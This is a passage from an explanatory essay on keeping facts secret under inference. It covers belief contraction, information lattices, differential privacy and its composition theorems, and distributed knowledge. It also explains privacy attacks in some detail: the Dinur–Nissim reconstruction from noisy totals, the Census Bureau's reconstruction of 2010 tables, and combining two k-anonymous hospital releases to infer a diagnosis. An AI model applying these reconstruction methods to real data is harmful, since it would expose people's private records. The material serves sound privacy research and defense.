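It overstates the practical loss, because most propositions interest no one. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is logically committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The Stanford Encyclopedia calls beliefs of this kind "merely derived", and describes models of belief that start from a smaller *belief base*, a list of the beliefs a person holds independently. Someone who loses a merely derived belief loses nothing beyond whatever supported it.

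If twenty facts are independent, so that any of them could be false whatever the truth about the others, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible worlds. Suppose one of the facts, *s*, is restricted, and the designer opens only the world that differs from the actual one in *s*. The knower may then learn the other nineteen facts and everything they entail, so only one of the twenty listed facts is lost. Half of all true propositions are still off limits, but these are *s* and compounds that depend on it, such as "if it rained in Lisbon on Tuesday, then *s*".

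Dependencies increase the number of facts the operator has to withhold. Because *c* and *e* together entail *v*, the operator must withhold *v* and one of the other two, which is two facts out of three. The number also depends on how the premise sets overlap. Withholding *e* breaks both {c, e} and {h, e}, the premise set that uses the hash function, but an operator who needs to release *e* must withhold both *c* and *h*.

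Counting propositions is also a poor way to choose between closed regions, because an absurd region can permit as many as a sensible one. Suppose the list includes the true statement that it rained in Lisbon, which has nothing to do with the log. The seven worlds become fourteen, and *v* is false in six of them. Opening any one of the six permits 4,096 of the 8,192 true propositions. But it did not rain in Lisbon in three of the six. A designer who opens one of those three has to withhold the fact that it rained, and the knower may instead learn "if it rained in Lisbon, then Nora visited the site".

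### Belief contraction

Philosophers and computer scientists faced the same choice when they studied how a rational person gives up a belief. Someone who stops believing *p* must also give up enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows, while keeping as many as possible. This is called *contraction*. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson came to it from work on changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors from work on conditional sentences. Their joint paper, *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials.

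The theory starts from the *remainders*, the largest subsets of a person's beliefs that do not entail *p*. "Largest" means that adding any of the missing beliefs would allow *p* to be inferred again. There is usually more than one remainder, just as there were three largest permitted sets for the server log. If the person starts out believing every truth, the remainders are those three sets.

Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied *maxichoice* contraction, in which the person keeps a single remainder. The 1985 paper covers a broader class called *partial meet* contraction. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps only the beliefs common to all of them. In *full meet* contraction, the extreme case, the function selects every remainder. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes these operations in terms of worlds. Maxichoice contraction opens one world in which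 *p* is false, full meet contraction opens all of them, and partial meet contraction opens one or more. For the server log, this gives seven possible results: three with one alternative world open, three with two and one with all three.

One reason to keep less than a whole remainder is that a region that permits as much as possible lets the knower infer *s* from any restricted fact that leaks. When only one alternative world is open, exactly one of *p* and "if *p* then *s*" is permitted, for every truth *p*. If *p* is restricted, it is false in the open world, so the conditional is true there and the knower may learn it. If *p* then leaks, the knower can combine it with the conditional to infer *s*.

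Under the option that leaves only "all false" open, the recipient may learn that *c*, *e* and *v* are all true or all false. If Nora's number then leaks, the recipient can infer that she visited the site, although the number alone doesn't reveal this. Under full meet contraction, the same leak would still leave the world "*c* only" open, so *v* would be safe. However, full meet contraction permits only eight of the 64 truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes both extremes as highly unrealistic accounts of belief.

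Partial meet contraction needs a selection function that logic alone doesn't provide. One proposal, developed by Adam Grove from David Lewis's work on conditionals, is to open the alternative worlds most similar to the actual one. If similarity means agreeing on as many of the listed statements as possible, this rule excludes worlds that differ needlessly about the rain in Lisbon. It doesn't decide between "*c* only" and "*e* only", because each differs from the actual world in two statements. Opening both avoids favoring either and lets the recipient learn that *c* or *e* is true, but not which.

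Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value in inquiry, so that people give up single facts before general laws, which explain more. A designer of a forbidden region may have reason to do the opposite and withhold general facts first, because one general fact can be a premise in many inferences to restricted facts. In a company where rank fixes salary, for example, withholding the pay scale protects everyone's salary at once. If the designer publishes the pay scale, they have to withhold each employee's rank.

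AGM contraction also differs from secrecy in its most disputed principle, *Recovery*, which requires that a person who gives up *p* and later accepts it again regain all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later reports that Cleopatra had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

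For secrets, Recovery means that one leak reveals everything else the designer withheld. Under any of the seven contractions of the server log, a recipient who learns *v* can infer both *c* and *e*, since *v* is false in every open world except the actual one. To prevent this, the designer must also open some world in which *v* is true and *c* or *e* is false. The region that permits only *c* does this by leaving "*c* and *v*" open. If *v* leaks, the recipient still cannot tell whether the log recorded the visit. Of the 56 closed regions that protect *v*, 49 have this extra protection, and none of those 49 is among the three that permit the most.

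A designer who cares only about a fixed list of facts can use a more direct method, *kernel contraction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as removing at least one member of every minimal set that entails *p*. These sets, called kernels, are the same as premise sets. The designer must again choose which members to remove, and engineers face the same choice when they look for the fewest facts to delete from a language model.

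### Regions made of questions

The designer of a region of facts chooses among truths, so a knower who sees the list of permitted facts may learn something from it. A region of questions avoids this, because the designer can write "the recipient may not learn whether Nora visited the site" without revealing the answer.

A question divides the possible worlds into *cells*, one for each possible answer. Someone who hears the answer learns which cell contains the actual world, but not which world in that cell is the actual one. One question is more detailed than another if its answer always fixes the other's answer, which happens when each of its cells lies entirely within one of the other's.

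Landauer and Redmond (1993), in *A Lattice of Information*, showed that divisions of this kind form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a unique least upper bound. The least upper bound of two questions is the least detailed question that fixes the answers to both. Morgan, in *A nondeterministic lattice of information*, explains that in security, values share a cell when a program does not let an attacker tell them apart. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, trace the idea to a little-known note that Claude Shannon published in 1953. Shannon's information theory measures how much information a source produces, but two sources can produce equal amounts about different things, so a designer protecting a particular secret needs to know which worlds an answer rules out.

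Hunt and colleagues illustrate the ordering with four colors: red, orange, green and blue. The question "Is it a primary color?" separates red and blue from orange and green. The question "Is it the color of a traffic light?" separates blue from the other three. The answer to one question does not always settle the other. Together, the answers divide the colors into three cells: red, blue, and the pair of orange and green. A third question, "Which primary color is it, if any?", produces the same three cells.

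Suppose that there are finitely many permitted questions, and that they are closed under joint answering, meaning that if two questions are permitted, the question that combines them is permitted too. The designer can combine two permitted questions, combine the result with another, and continue until none are left. The final combination is also permitted, and its answer determines the answers to all the others. So there is exactly one most detailed permitted question, apart from differences in wording.

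The permitted questions can be combined into a single question. Any question whose answer this combined question settles must be permitted too, because the knower can infer the answer. A closed region therefore consists of every question that the combined question leaves unsettled. To specify the region, the designer only has to choose one division of the possible worlds into cells, which determines how finely the knower may distinguish between worlds.

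This division must leave each restricted question undetermined, as Nash and colleagues define the term. Even then, a leak is still possible in the actual case, as the example of the student's advisor showed.

The server log has the same difficulty. Each of the most detailed permitted questions that leave *v* undetermined distinguishes all the worlds except one pair, where *v* is true in one world and false in the other. Since *v* is true in four worlds and false in three, there are twelve such pairs. Only three include the actual world, and these correspond to the three largest sets of permitted truths. For the other nine, a truthful answer would reveal whether *v* is true.

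A stricter designer may want to hide the answer to a restricted question whatever the actual world is. Every cell must then contain worlds with different answers, which can severely limit what the knower may learn. To hide whether the color is red, every cell would have to contain red and at least one other color. There is only one red in the example, so there can be only one cell, and the knower may learn nothing about the color.

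Hiding whether the color is primary requires withholding less, because two colors are primary and two are not. The designer can pair red with orange and blue with green, or red with green and blue with orange. Either division tells the knower something about the color without revealing whether it is primary. As with the two coin tosses, each answer is harmless alone, but the two together identify the color. So more than one closed region of questions can also protect the same secret, though each region has a single most detailed permitted question.

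The existence of a single most detailed question also depends on each question having a definite answer in each world. Morgan reports that a generalization to programs that make random choices still has an ordering but is no longer a lattice, so two disclosures do not always have a unique least combination.

### One or the other, but not both

Designers sometimes want to let the knower choose between closed regions. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu, 2023) gives the example of researchers who need data about the participants in a medical trial. Height, age and weight together might identify a participant, so a researcher may learn any two but not all three. Law firms use a similar rule, often called a "Chinese wall". *A Quantale of Information* (Hunt and Sands, 2021) describes a firm that represents both sides of a dispute. The firm may let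 a lawyer work for either side, but a lawyer who has seen one side's sensitive information may not see the other's.

No single division of the possible worlds can express such a rule. In the medical trial, the most detailed permitted question would have to fix the answers to all three permitted pairs: height and age, height and weight, and age and weight. But it would then also fix height, age and weight together, which the rule forbids. Any less detailed question would make at least one of the permitted pairs unavailable.

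Hunt and Sands therefore represent the rule by a set of divisions instead of one. A disclosure complies if, in each possible world, at least one permitted division would have revealed everything the knower learns. That division may differ from world to world. For example, a program might use one input to decide whether to reveal something about a second input or a third. A conventional analysis would report that the output depends on all three inputs, but would miss that no single run reveals anything about both the second and the third. The program's choice may also reveal something about the first input, so Hunt and Sands count that information too.

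This flexibility requires the record-keeping that a closed region was meant to avoid. Once a researcher has received a participant's height and age, the participant's weight is off limits to that researcher, though a colleague who has asked for nothing yet may still receive it.

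## How small disclosures add up

An inference-closed region can still leak information about a restricted fact, because closure only stops the knower from becoming certain of it. Suppose the recipient of the server log initially considers all seven possible worlds equally likely. The restricted fact *v*, that Nora has visited the hospital's website, is true in four of them, so its probability is 4/7, or about 57%. Then the recipient learns *c*, that her number is 17. Three worlds remain ("all true", "*c* and *v*" and "*c* only"), and *v* is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 2/3, or about 67%, even though the region that permits only *c* is closed.

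A designer might therefore want a stricter, probabilistic kind of closure, in which nothing permitted changes the probability of a restricted fact. In this example, only the region that permits nothing new qualifies. For the probability to stay at 4/7, *v* must be true in exactly four-sevenths of the remaining worlds, so their number must be a multiple of seven, and none of the seven worlds can be ruled out.

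A more practical aim is to limit how far the probability can move. A convenient way to measure this is with odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Learning *c* raised the odds of *v* from 4/3 to 2, multiplying them by 1.5. One such shift may be tolerable, but many together can bring the knower close to certainty.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact totals

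In the earlier example, subtracting one exact total from another revealed the manager's salary. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding small errors to every total offers little protection if the recipient can ask for enough totals.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof with a database of *n* people. Each person has a secret that is either 1 or 0, such as whether they have had a certain illness. An attacker knows everything else about them and may ask how many people in a group have a 1. The attacker must define each group by characteristics such as age or occupation, not by name. Each answer may be wrong by up to E.

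In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of 1s and 0s that matches every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list matches. Dinur and Nissim showed that any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

To see why, suppose a list is wrong about more than 4E people. Some of them have a 1 where the list has a 0, and the others have a 0 where the list has a 1. One of these two groups must contain more than 2E people. The true count for that group and the list's count differ by the size of the group, which is more than 2E, so no answer can be within E of both. The true count is within E of the answer, so the list's count is not, and the attacker will have rejected the list. The attacker does not need to know which group exposes a bad list, because the questions cover every group.

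With 100 people and answers that may be wrong by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 80 of the secrets right. This can happen even though the answers do not entail any of them. Changing one person's secret changes each count by at most 1, so if no answer was actually wrong by more than 4, the changed list still fits every answer. The attacker still gets most of the secrets right because every list that fits the answers closely resembles the actual one.

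How much 80 correct answers reveal depends on how many an attacker could get right by guessing. If half of the 100 people have had the illness, tossing a coin for each person would get about 50 right. If only five have had it, an attacker could get 95 right by writing 0 for everyone.

Asking about every group of 100 people would take more than 10³⁰ questions. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs a number of questions that is only proportional to *n*, provided that the errors are well below √n. The attacker

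1. asks about groups chosen at random,
2. uses linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of inequalities, to find a number between 0 and 1 for each person so that all the answers fit, and
3. rounds each number to 0 or 1.

Random groups work because they usually reveal large mistakes. If two lists disagree about *m* people, their counts for a random group typically differ by something like √m, since disagreements in opposite directions seldom cancel exactly. A list with many mistakes will therefore conflict with at least one answer. The number of mistakes a list can contain without conflicting with any answer grows with the square of E, so the attack is accurate when E is small compared with √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

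Sampling explains the √n threshold. If a statistician computed every answer from a random half of the records and then doubled it, the errors would be roughly √n, and nobody could rebuild the unused half. But the answers might still expose everyone in the half that was used, so, as Cohen and colleagues emphasize, preventing reconstruction does not by itself preserve privacy.

Making a few answers very inaccurate does not help much either. The fast attack still works if only three-quarters of the answers have small errors and the rest are far off. It can use ordinary questions, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Some simpler kinds of question, including histograms, do not allow this attack.

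### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

According to *Anonymization*, a review of methods for protecting personal data, the only documented attack of this kind on real statistics that an agency had chosen to publish is the US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before compiling the tables, it had swapped some households between locations. It kept the swapped file confidential but assumed that totals drawn from it needed no further protection.

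*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, three tables were enough to describe the only resident. The first lists one person, who is White, the second adds that this person is a man aged 25 to 29, and the third that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to find a list of residents that would produce all the published counts.

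They also calculated how much two such lists could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. An outsider could do the same calculation from the published tables and so would know which blocks they had rebuilt correctly. In an earlier run without two of the tables on race, the list was unique for only 83 million people, so adding those tables eliminated the last alternatives for another 14 million.

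These results have two limits. The rebuilt records match the swapped file, so some of them describe a household that lived elsewhere. They also give exact ages only up to 21 and put older people in age groups, most of which cover several years.

The tables contain no names, so the researchers matched each record's block, sex and age with a file that included names, then read off the person's race and ethnicity. In one test they used commercial data from around 2010, which was often inaccurate. In another they took the names, sexes and ages from the census itself, to imitate an outsider with excellent information.

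Critics had already challenged earlier versions of this work. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had not compared this figure with chance. In their simulation, a random age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, so most of the Bureau's matches could have been due to chance. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records.

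The Bureau's later figures support Ruggles and Van Riper for the population as a whole. With the commercial names, the attack correctly identified race and ethnicity in 41.2% of the cases it attempted. Guessing that everyone belonged to the block's most common group would have been right in 45.9% of cases.

The results were very different for people who did not belong to that group and were the only person of their sex and age group on a block with a unique reconstruction. Using the better file of names, the researchers tried to identify the race and ethnicity of 2.4 million such people and were right about 2.3 million, or 95.2%. Guessing the most common group would have been right for 2.5% of them, and guessing in proportion to the block's population for 20.2%. However, an outsider could not have selected exactly these people, because the researchers used confidential responses to find who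 differed from their neighbors.

The unique reconstructions also rebut Muralidhar's objection for 70% of blocks, though not for exact ages above 21 or for the remaining blocks. A separate question is whether anyone would attempt such an attack. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the census, found no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

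### Two anonymous releases

The Census Bureau at least had access to all its own tables. Often the tables that together reveal a secret come from organizations that don't know what the others plan to publish.

Many such organizations have relied on *k-anonymity*. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on every detail an outsider might already know, such as age and zip code. The publisher makes those details vaguer, for example by replacing an exact age with "under 30", but leaves the sensitive column, such as a diagnosis, exact.

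Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith's *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes two hospitals in the same city that publish tables of this kind. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals.

| Release | Records that could be Alice's | Diagnoses in those records |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (*k* = 4) | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection |
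| Second hospital (*k* = 6) | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis, flu, cancer |

AIDS is the only diagnosis on both lists, so if she went to both hospitals with the same condition, it must be AIDS. Each hospital kept its promise, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own table.

Ganta and colleagues measured how often comparing two anonymized datasets reveals a person's secret. From each of two census databases, they drew two overlapping samples with 5,000 people in common. They anonymized the samples separately, with *k* = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. In the second database, it narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for around 95% of them. The researchers assumed that an attacker could always find the group of records that included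 a given person, which only some anonymization methods allow.

A larger *k* reduced the damage but made the tables less precise. Two refinements of *k*-anonymity, which also require a suitable mix of sensitive values in each group, remained vulnerable because two lists can each be varied and still have only one item in common.

### Limiting how far the odds can move

*Differential privacy* is a condition on the procedure that produces a release, and it survives combination with other releases. Its definition compares two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

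Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. Smaller values give more protection. An exact count cannot meet this condition for any ε, so the procedure must use randomness. If the true count is 7, an exact count outputs "7" with probability 1, but if one person's record changes and the count becomes 8, that probability drops to 0.

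A survey asking whether people have had an illness can use coin tosses to limit what each answer reveals. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has had the illness then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

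The ratio matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds afterward = odds before × Pr(output if true) / Pr(output if false)

A "yes" in the survey triples the odds that the respondent has had the illness, and a "no" divides them by three. More generally, if a recipient knows every record in a database except one person's, an ε-differentially private release can multiply or divide the odds of any statement about that record by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so a probability of 50% can rise to at most 52.5%.

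Ganta and colleagues interpret the guarantee more broadly to mean that outsiders, whatever they already know, will draw nearly the same conclusions whether or not a given person's data was included. They also prove that a common relaxation of the definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side, still gives a meaningful guarantee of this kind. The relaxation allows an output that would reveal a great deal if that output is sufficiently improbable.

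### A hundred releases

Suppose an organization makes two releases from the same records, with independent noise, and each has a privacy loss of 0.1. Changing one record multiplies the probability of each output by at most e^0.1, so it multiplies the probability of the pair by at most e^0.2. The rule that privacy losses add up is called the *basic composition theorem*. If *k* releases each have a loss of ε, their total loss is at most *k*ε, and any allowances δ add up in the same way. The theorem holds even if the recipient chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

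One hundred releases with ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most 10, so together they could change the odds by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To reach that limit, every release would have to shift the odds as far as possible in the same direction. In a coin survey with ε = 0.1, each answer matches the truth only 52.5% of the time, so the chance that a hundred answers all match it is about one in 10²⁸.

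The *advanced composition theorem* takes advantage of this. If the organization accepts a small probability δ that the odds will move further than promised, the total loss is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term allows for chance variation. Shifts in both directions partly cancel, so their sum tends to grow with √k instead of *k*. The second term allows for the average shift, since releases tend to move the odds slightly more toward the truth than away from it. When ε is small, the average shift is at most about ε²/2 per release, measured on the same scale as ε, and the formula allows about twice that. With *k* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in a million, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 6.3.

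The following table shows what these limits mean for someone who initially gives a statement about a person odds of 1 to 1,000.

| Releases and theorem | Total loss | Largest factor | Highest probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 100 releases, basic | 10 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 100 releases, advanced | 6.3 | 550 | 35% |

These are upper limits on what a recipient could conclude, and the usual shift is much smaller. In the last row, the limit has up to a one-in-a-million chance of failing. For these values of ε and δ, the basic theorem gives a lower total than the advanced theorem when there are 34 or fewer releases.

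Researchers have since improved the advanced bound. *When Does Quantum Differential Privacy Compose?* (2026) uses a version with a smaller second term, which gives about 5.8 for the same hundred releases. A simpler version in *Fast-MWEM* (2026) gives about 7.3. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits Kairouz and colleagues with the exact answer for releases that all satisfy the same condition. In this example, the exact answer is about 4.8 with the same δ. Any further improvement requires knowing more about the releases. For instance, Ghazi and colleagues obtained a tighter bound for procedures that also meet a second limit on how much one record can change the output probabilities.

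### A budget that runs out

Composition lets an organization treat leakage as a budget. The organization sets a maximum total loss, subtracts the loss from each release, and stops publishing from those records when nothing is left. Under the basic theorem, a budget of 10 allows a hundred releases at 0.1 each. The organization could instead use 5 on one important table and divide the rest among fifty others. The budget is not restored over time, because recipients keep what they have learned.

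With differential privacy, the reviewer of fifty permitted facts can add up the privacy losses of the fifty releases instead of examining every combination of facts, which was not feasible. The reviewer doesn't need to anticipate how a clever recipient might combine the releases, because no processing of the outputs can increase the total loss unless it uses the original data again.

The loss ε can be added up across releases because it limits the effect of each release whatever the recipient has learned before. Recording how far each fact moves the odds of one particular secret would not be enough. If the secret is whether two fair coin tosses differ, learning either toss alone leaves the odds unchanged, so each would be recorded as revealing nothing, even though together they reveal the secret.

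The theorems do not determine how large the privacy budget should be. A smaller budget requires more noise or fewer releases. Dinur and Nissim's result shows that no method can avoid this tradeoff entirely, because accurate answers to enough questions will expose most of the records.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack on the most exposed group. The attack was correct in 21.8% of attempts, down from 95.2% and close to the 20.2% expected from proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households would have reduced the figure only to 77.9%.

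The Bureau can no longer use this method. An order from the Department of Commerce, effective June 4, 2026, bans adding noise to any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must favor publishing coarser statistics and may withhold figures only as a last resort, according to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026). The department argues that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in its data, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, told the same outlet that the data for drawing voting districts after 2030 would lose a lot of detail.

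Coarser tables still give exact counts, so they have no finite privacy loss (ε) to add up. The Census Bureau again has to work out what its tables reveal when combined. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, told Talking Points Memo that outsiders can often undo coarsening and suppression (*Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*).

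### One person's record and a general fact

Differential privacy limits how much a release reveals about a person as a result of their record being in the database. It does not prevent people from learning about that person in other ways. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer with 96.7% confidence that she is White. They could infer this equally well if she had never answered the census, so her answer has not leaked. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can block all such inferences.

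The coin survey shows how a procedure can hide each answer and still reveal a general fact. If a share *p* of the population has had the illness, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 40% of 10,000 respondents say "yes", the best estimate of *p* is 30%, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Yet no respondent's answer changes the odds that they have had the illness by more than a factor of three, and changing one answer would move the estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

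The protection weakens quickly for facts that depend on several records. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε, so changing *m* records can multiply it by up to e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, an output from a single release can be up to about 22,000 times as likely under one database as under another that differs in 100 records. The same limit applies to one person's record after a hundred releases.

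If smoking didn't cause lung cancer, thousands of medical records would be different, and differential privacy's limit for a change to that many records is too large to hide a general fact like this. Researchers value differential privacy for this reason, since they can learn that smoking causes cancer without learning who has it. But it doesn't help a designer whose region contains the general fact. The designer could redefine ε to cover changes to all the relevant records at once, but the noise would then have to hide their combined effect, and the release would be of little use to anyone studying smoking and cancer.

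## Outside facts, pooled knowledge and reasoning power

Inference closure is defined relative to the knower's background knowledge and rules of inference, so a region that is closed against one person may be open to someone who has read more, talks to a well-placed colleague, or reasons better. Differential privacy, by contrast, gives the same guarantee whatever a recipient already knows.

### A remark about Terry Gross

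In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let people learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal for every possible recipient.

In their example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little to a person who doesn't know the average, but anyone who looks it up can work out her exact height. Removing her record from the database would not prevent this, because the published average reveals her height even if she was never in the database.

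The average and the remark form a premise set, and the publisher controls only the average. Such premise sets arise easily. By the earlier proof about conditionals, a closed region that contains a truth *s* and permits a truth *p* must also contain the conditional "if *p* then *s*". A designer can decline to publish the conditional but cannot take it away from a recipient who already has it. As long as that recipient can't yet infer *s*, some closed region around *s* still exists, but it has to contain *p*, which the designer's original region permitted.

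### Side information that is harmless alone

Dwork and Naor's theorem concerns side information that is useless until the release appears. Suppose a hospital is about to report whether admissions to its surgical department rose last year. Outsiders consider a rise as likely as not, whatever the result of Nora's medical test. One of them then learns from somebody who has seen the records that Nora's test was positive if and only if surgical admissions rose. This doesn't change the odds of a positive test, but when the report comes out, the outsider can infer Nora's result.

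The method is the exclusive-or of the two coin tosses. Cryptographers use it in the *one-time pad*, which hides a message by combining it with a random string of the same length. Here the hospital's statistics serve as the random string, so publishing them reveals the message.

Adding noise to the report makes this harder but does not prevent it. Suppose the report covers five departments, each with an even chance of showing a rise, independently of the others and of Nora's test. The outsider has five statements of the same form, one for each department. If noise makes at most two of the five published answers wrong, at least three statements give the correct result, so the outsider can go with the majority. Dwork and Naor use more efficient error-correcting codes for the same purpose.

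Their proof makes several assumptions. The release must be useful, meaning that recipients learn answers they could not reliably have guessed. Dwork and Naor measure this by *min-entropy*: answers have a min-entropy of *b* bits if the best single guess at all of them is right with probability 2⁻ᵇ. To hide a secret of ℓ bits, the proof needs somewhat more than 3ℓ bits of min-entropy, and more again if the release is noisy. The data must nearly always contain a secret of that length, and the release must rarely expose one to somebody who has no side information. Then an adversary with both the release and the side information succeeds more often than anyone with the side information alone, by at least

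1 − (γ + μ + ν + 2^−ℓ)

Here γ is the chance that the data contains no such secret, μ bounds the chance that someone without side information discovers one, and ν measures how far the pad falls short of perfect randomness. With a ten-bit secret and γ, μ and ν each at 1%, the difference is about 97 percentage points.

The theorem does not apply to a release of random noise, but only because nobody learns anything from it. A publisher also cannot rely on the attack being too much work, because if the secret is easy to find in the data, the side information is easy to prepare and use. Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended reader has the key. A statistical database cannot separate the analyst from the adversary in this way, since both receive the same release and may be the same person.

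Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". Whoever composed the statement about surgical admissions must have known Nora's result and could have revealed it directly. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often real recipients hold damaging side information, though it is easy to imagine someone casually comparing heights. It does rule out an unconditional promise that a release is safe, so a publisher has to specify which outside facts the promise allows for.

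### Limiting the harm that a release adds

Dwork and Naor respond with a weaker guarantee, differential privacy, which limits only the harm that comes from including a person's record. If an insurance company consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her presence in it will hardly affect her chance of coverage. The company may still turn her down because of something it learned there, but withholding her record would probably not have prevented the refusal.

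This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to take part in a survey. It is less useful to a designer who wants to keep a fact from a knower by every route, because differential privacy lets through general facts such as the average height of Lithuanian women. That designer has to estimate what the knower already has or can look up, and withhold enough that the restricted fact can't be inferred even with that knowledge. The estimate can go out of date quickly. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered documents could use the missing material as soon as a search tool supplied it.

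### Knowers who compare notes

Under the rule for the medical trial, a researcher could learn any two of a participant's height, age and weight. If one researcher asks for height and age and a colleague asks for height and weight, both have followed the rule, but they can learn all three by sharing their answers.

Logicians describe this using *distributed knowledge*, which is roughly what a group would know if its members pooled their knowledge. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every world that all its members consider possible, so a world is excluded for the group if even one member can rule it out.

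Suppose the operator of the server log gives one recipient only *c* (Nora's number is 17) and another only *e* (number 17 visited the hospital's website). The restricted fact *v* is that Nora has visited the site.

| Knower | Worlds still possible |
|---|---|
| Recipient of *c* | all true; *c* and *v*; *c* only |
| Recipient of *e* | all true; *e* and *v*; *e* only |
| The two together | all true |

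Each recipient has an alternative world in which *v* is false, so each region is closed. But these worlds differ. The recipient of *e* can rule out "*c* only", and the recipient of *c* can rule out "*e* only", so together they know *v*.

To protect a fact from a group, the designer must leave the same alternative world open for every member. In practice, this means treating the group as one knower and closing the region against everything that any member may learn. The operator who wants to hide *v* from both recipients can give the pair only *c* or only *e*, although each recipient could safely have had one of the two if they never spoke.

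As with permitted facts, testing the whole group also covers every smaller group, because adding a member can only rule out more possible worlds. If the whole group fails the test, the region may still be safe as long as only small groups share what they know, as with the holders of pieces in Shamir's secret sharing.

### What people can pass on

*Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) applies these ideas to a company that sells access to two servers. The servers hold the same kinds of information as the two tables of the server log. Under the European Union's data protection law, the company may sell a customer access to either server but not to both.

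Dong argues that distributed knowledge can overstate what people learn from each other, because people share only what they know. Dong therefore defines a weaker kind of pooling, in which a customer knows φ with a server's help if the server knows some statement ψ and the customer knows that ψ implies φ. Anything the customer knows alone is also known with help, and anything known with help is distributed knowledge of the pair, but the reverse does not always hold.

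Two people can have distributed knowledge of a fact without being able to learn it by talking to each other. For example, Ana saw a thief and would recognize his face. Ben didn't see the theft, but he would recognize his neighbor Smith, who is the thief. Ana can rule out every world in which the thief's face differs from the one she saw, and Ben can rule out every world in which Smith's face differs from the one he knows. If no two people look alike, only worlds in which Smith is the thief remain, so the pair has distributed knowledge of his guilt. But if neither can describe a face well enough, they can't discover this from a conversation, though they could with a photograph of Smith.

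Distributed knowledge is the safer standard for a designer, because a region closed against it stays closed however well the members communicate. If the region is closed only against what members can currently put into words, it may open when someone shares a photograph that shows what they couldn't describe.

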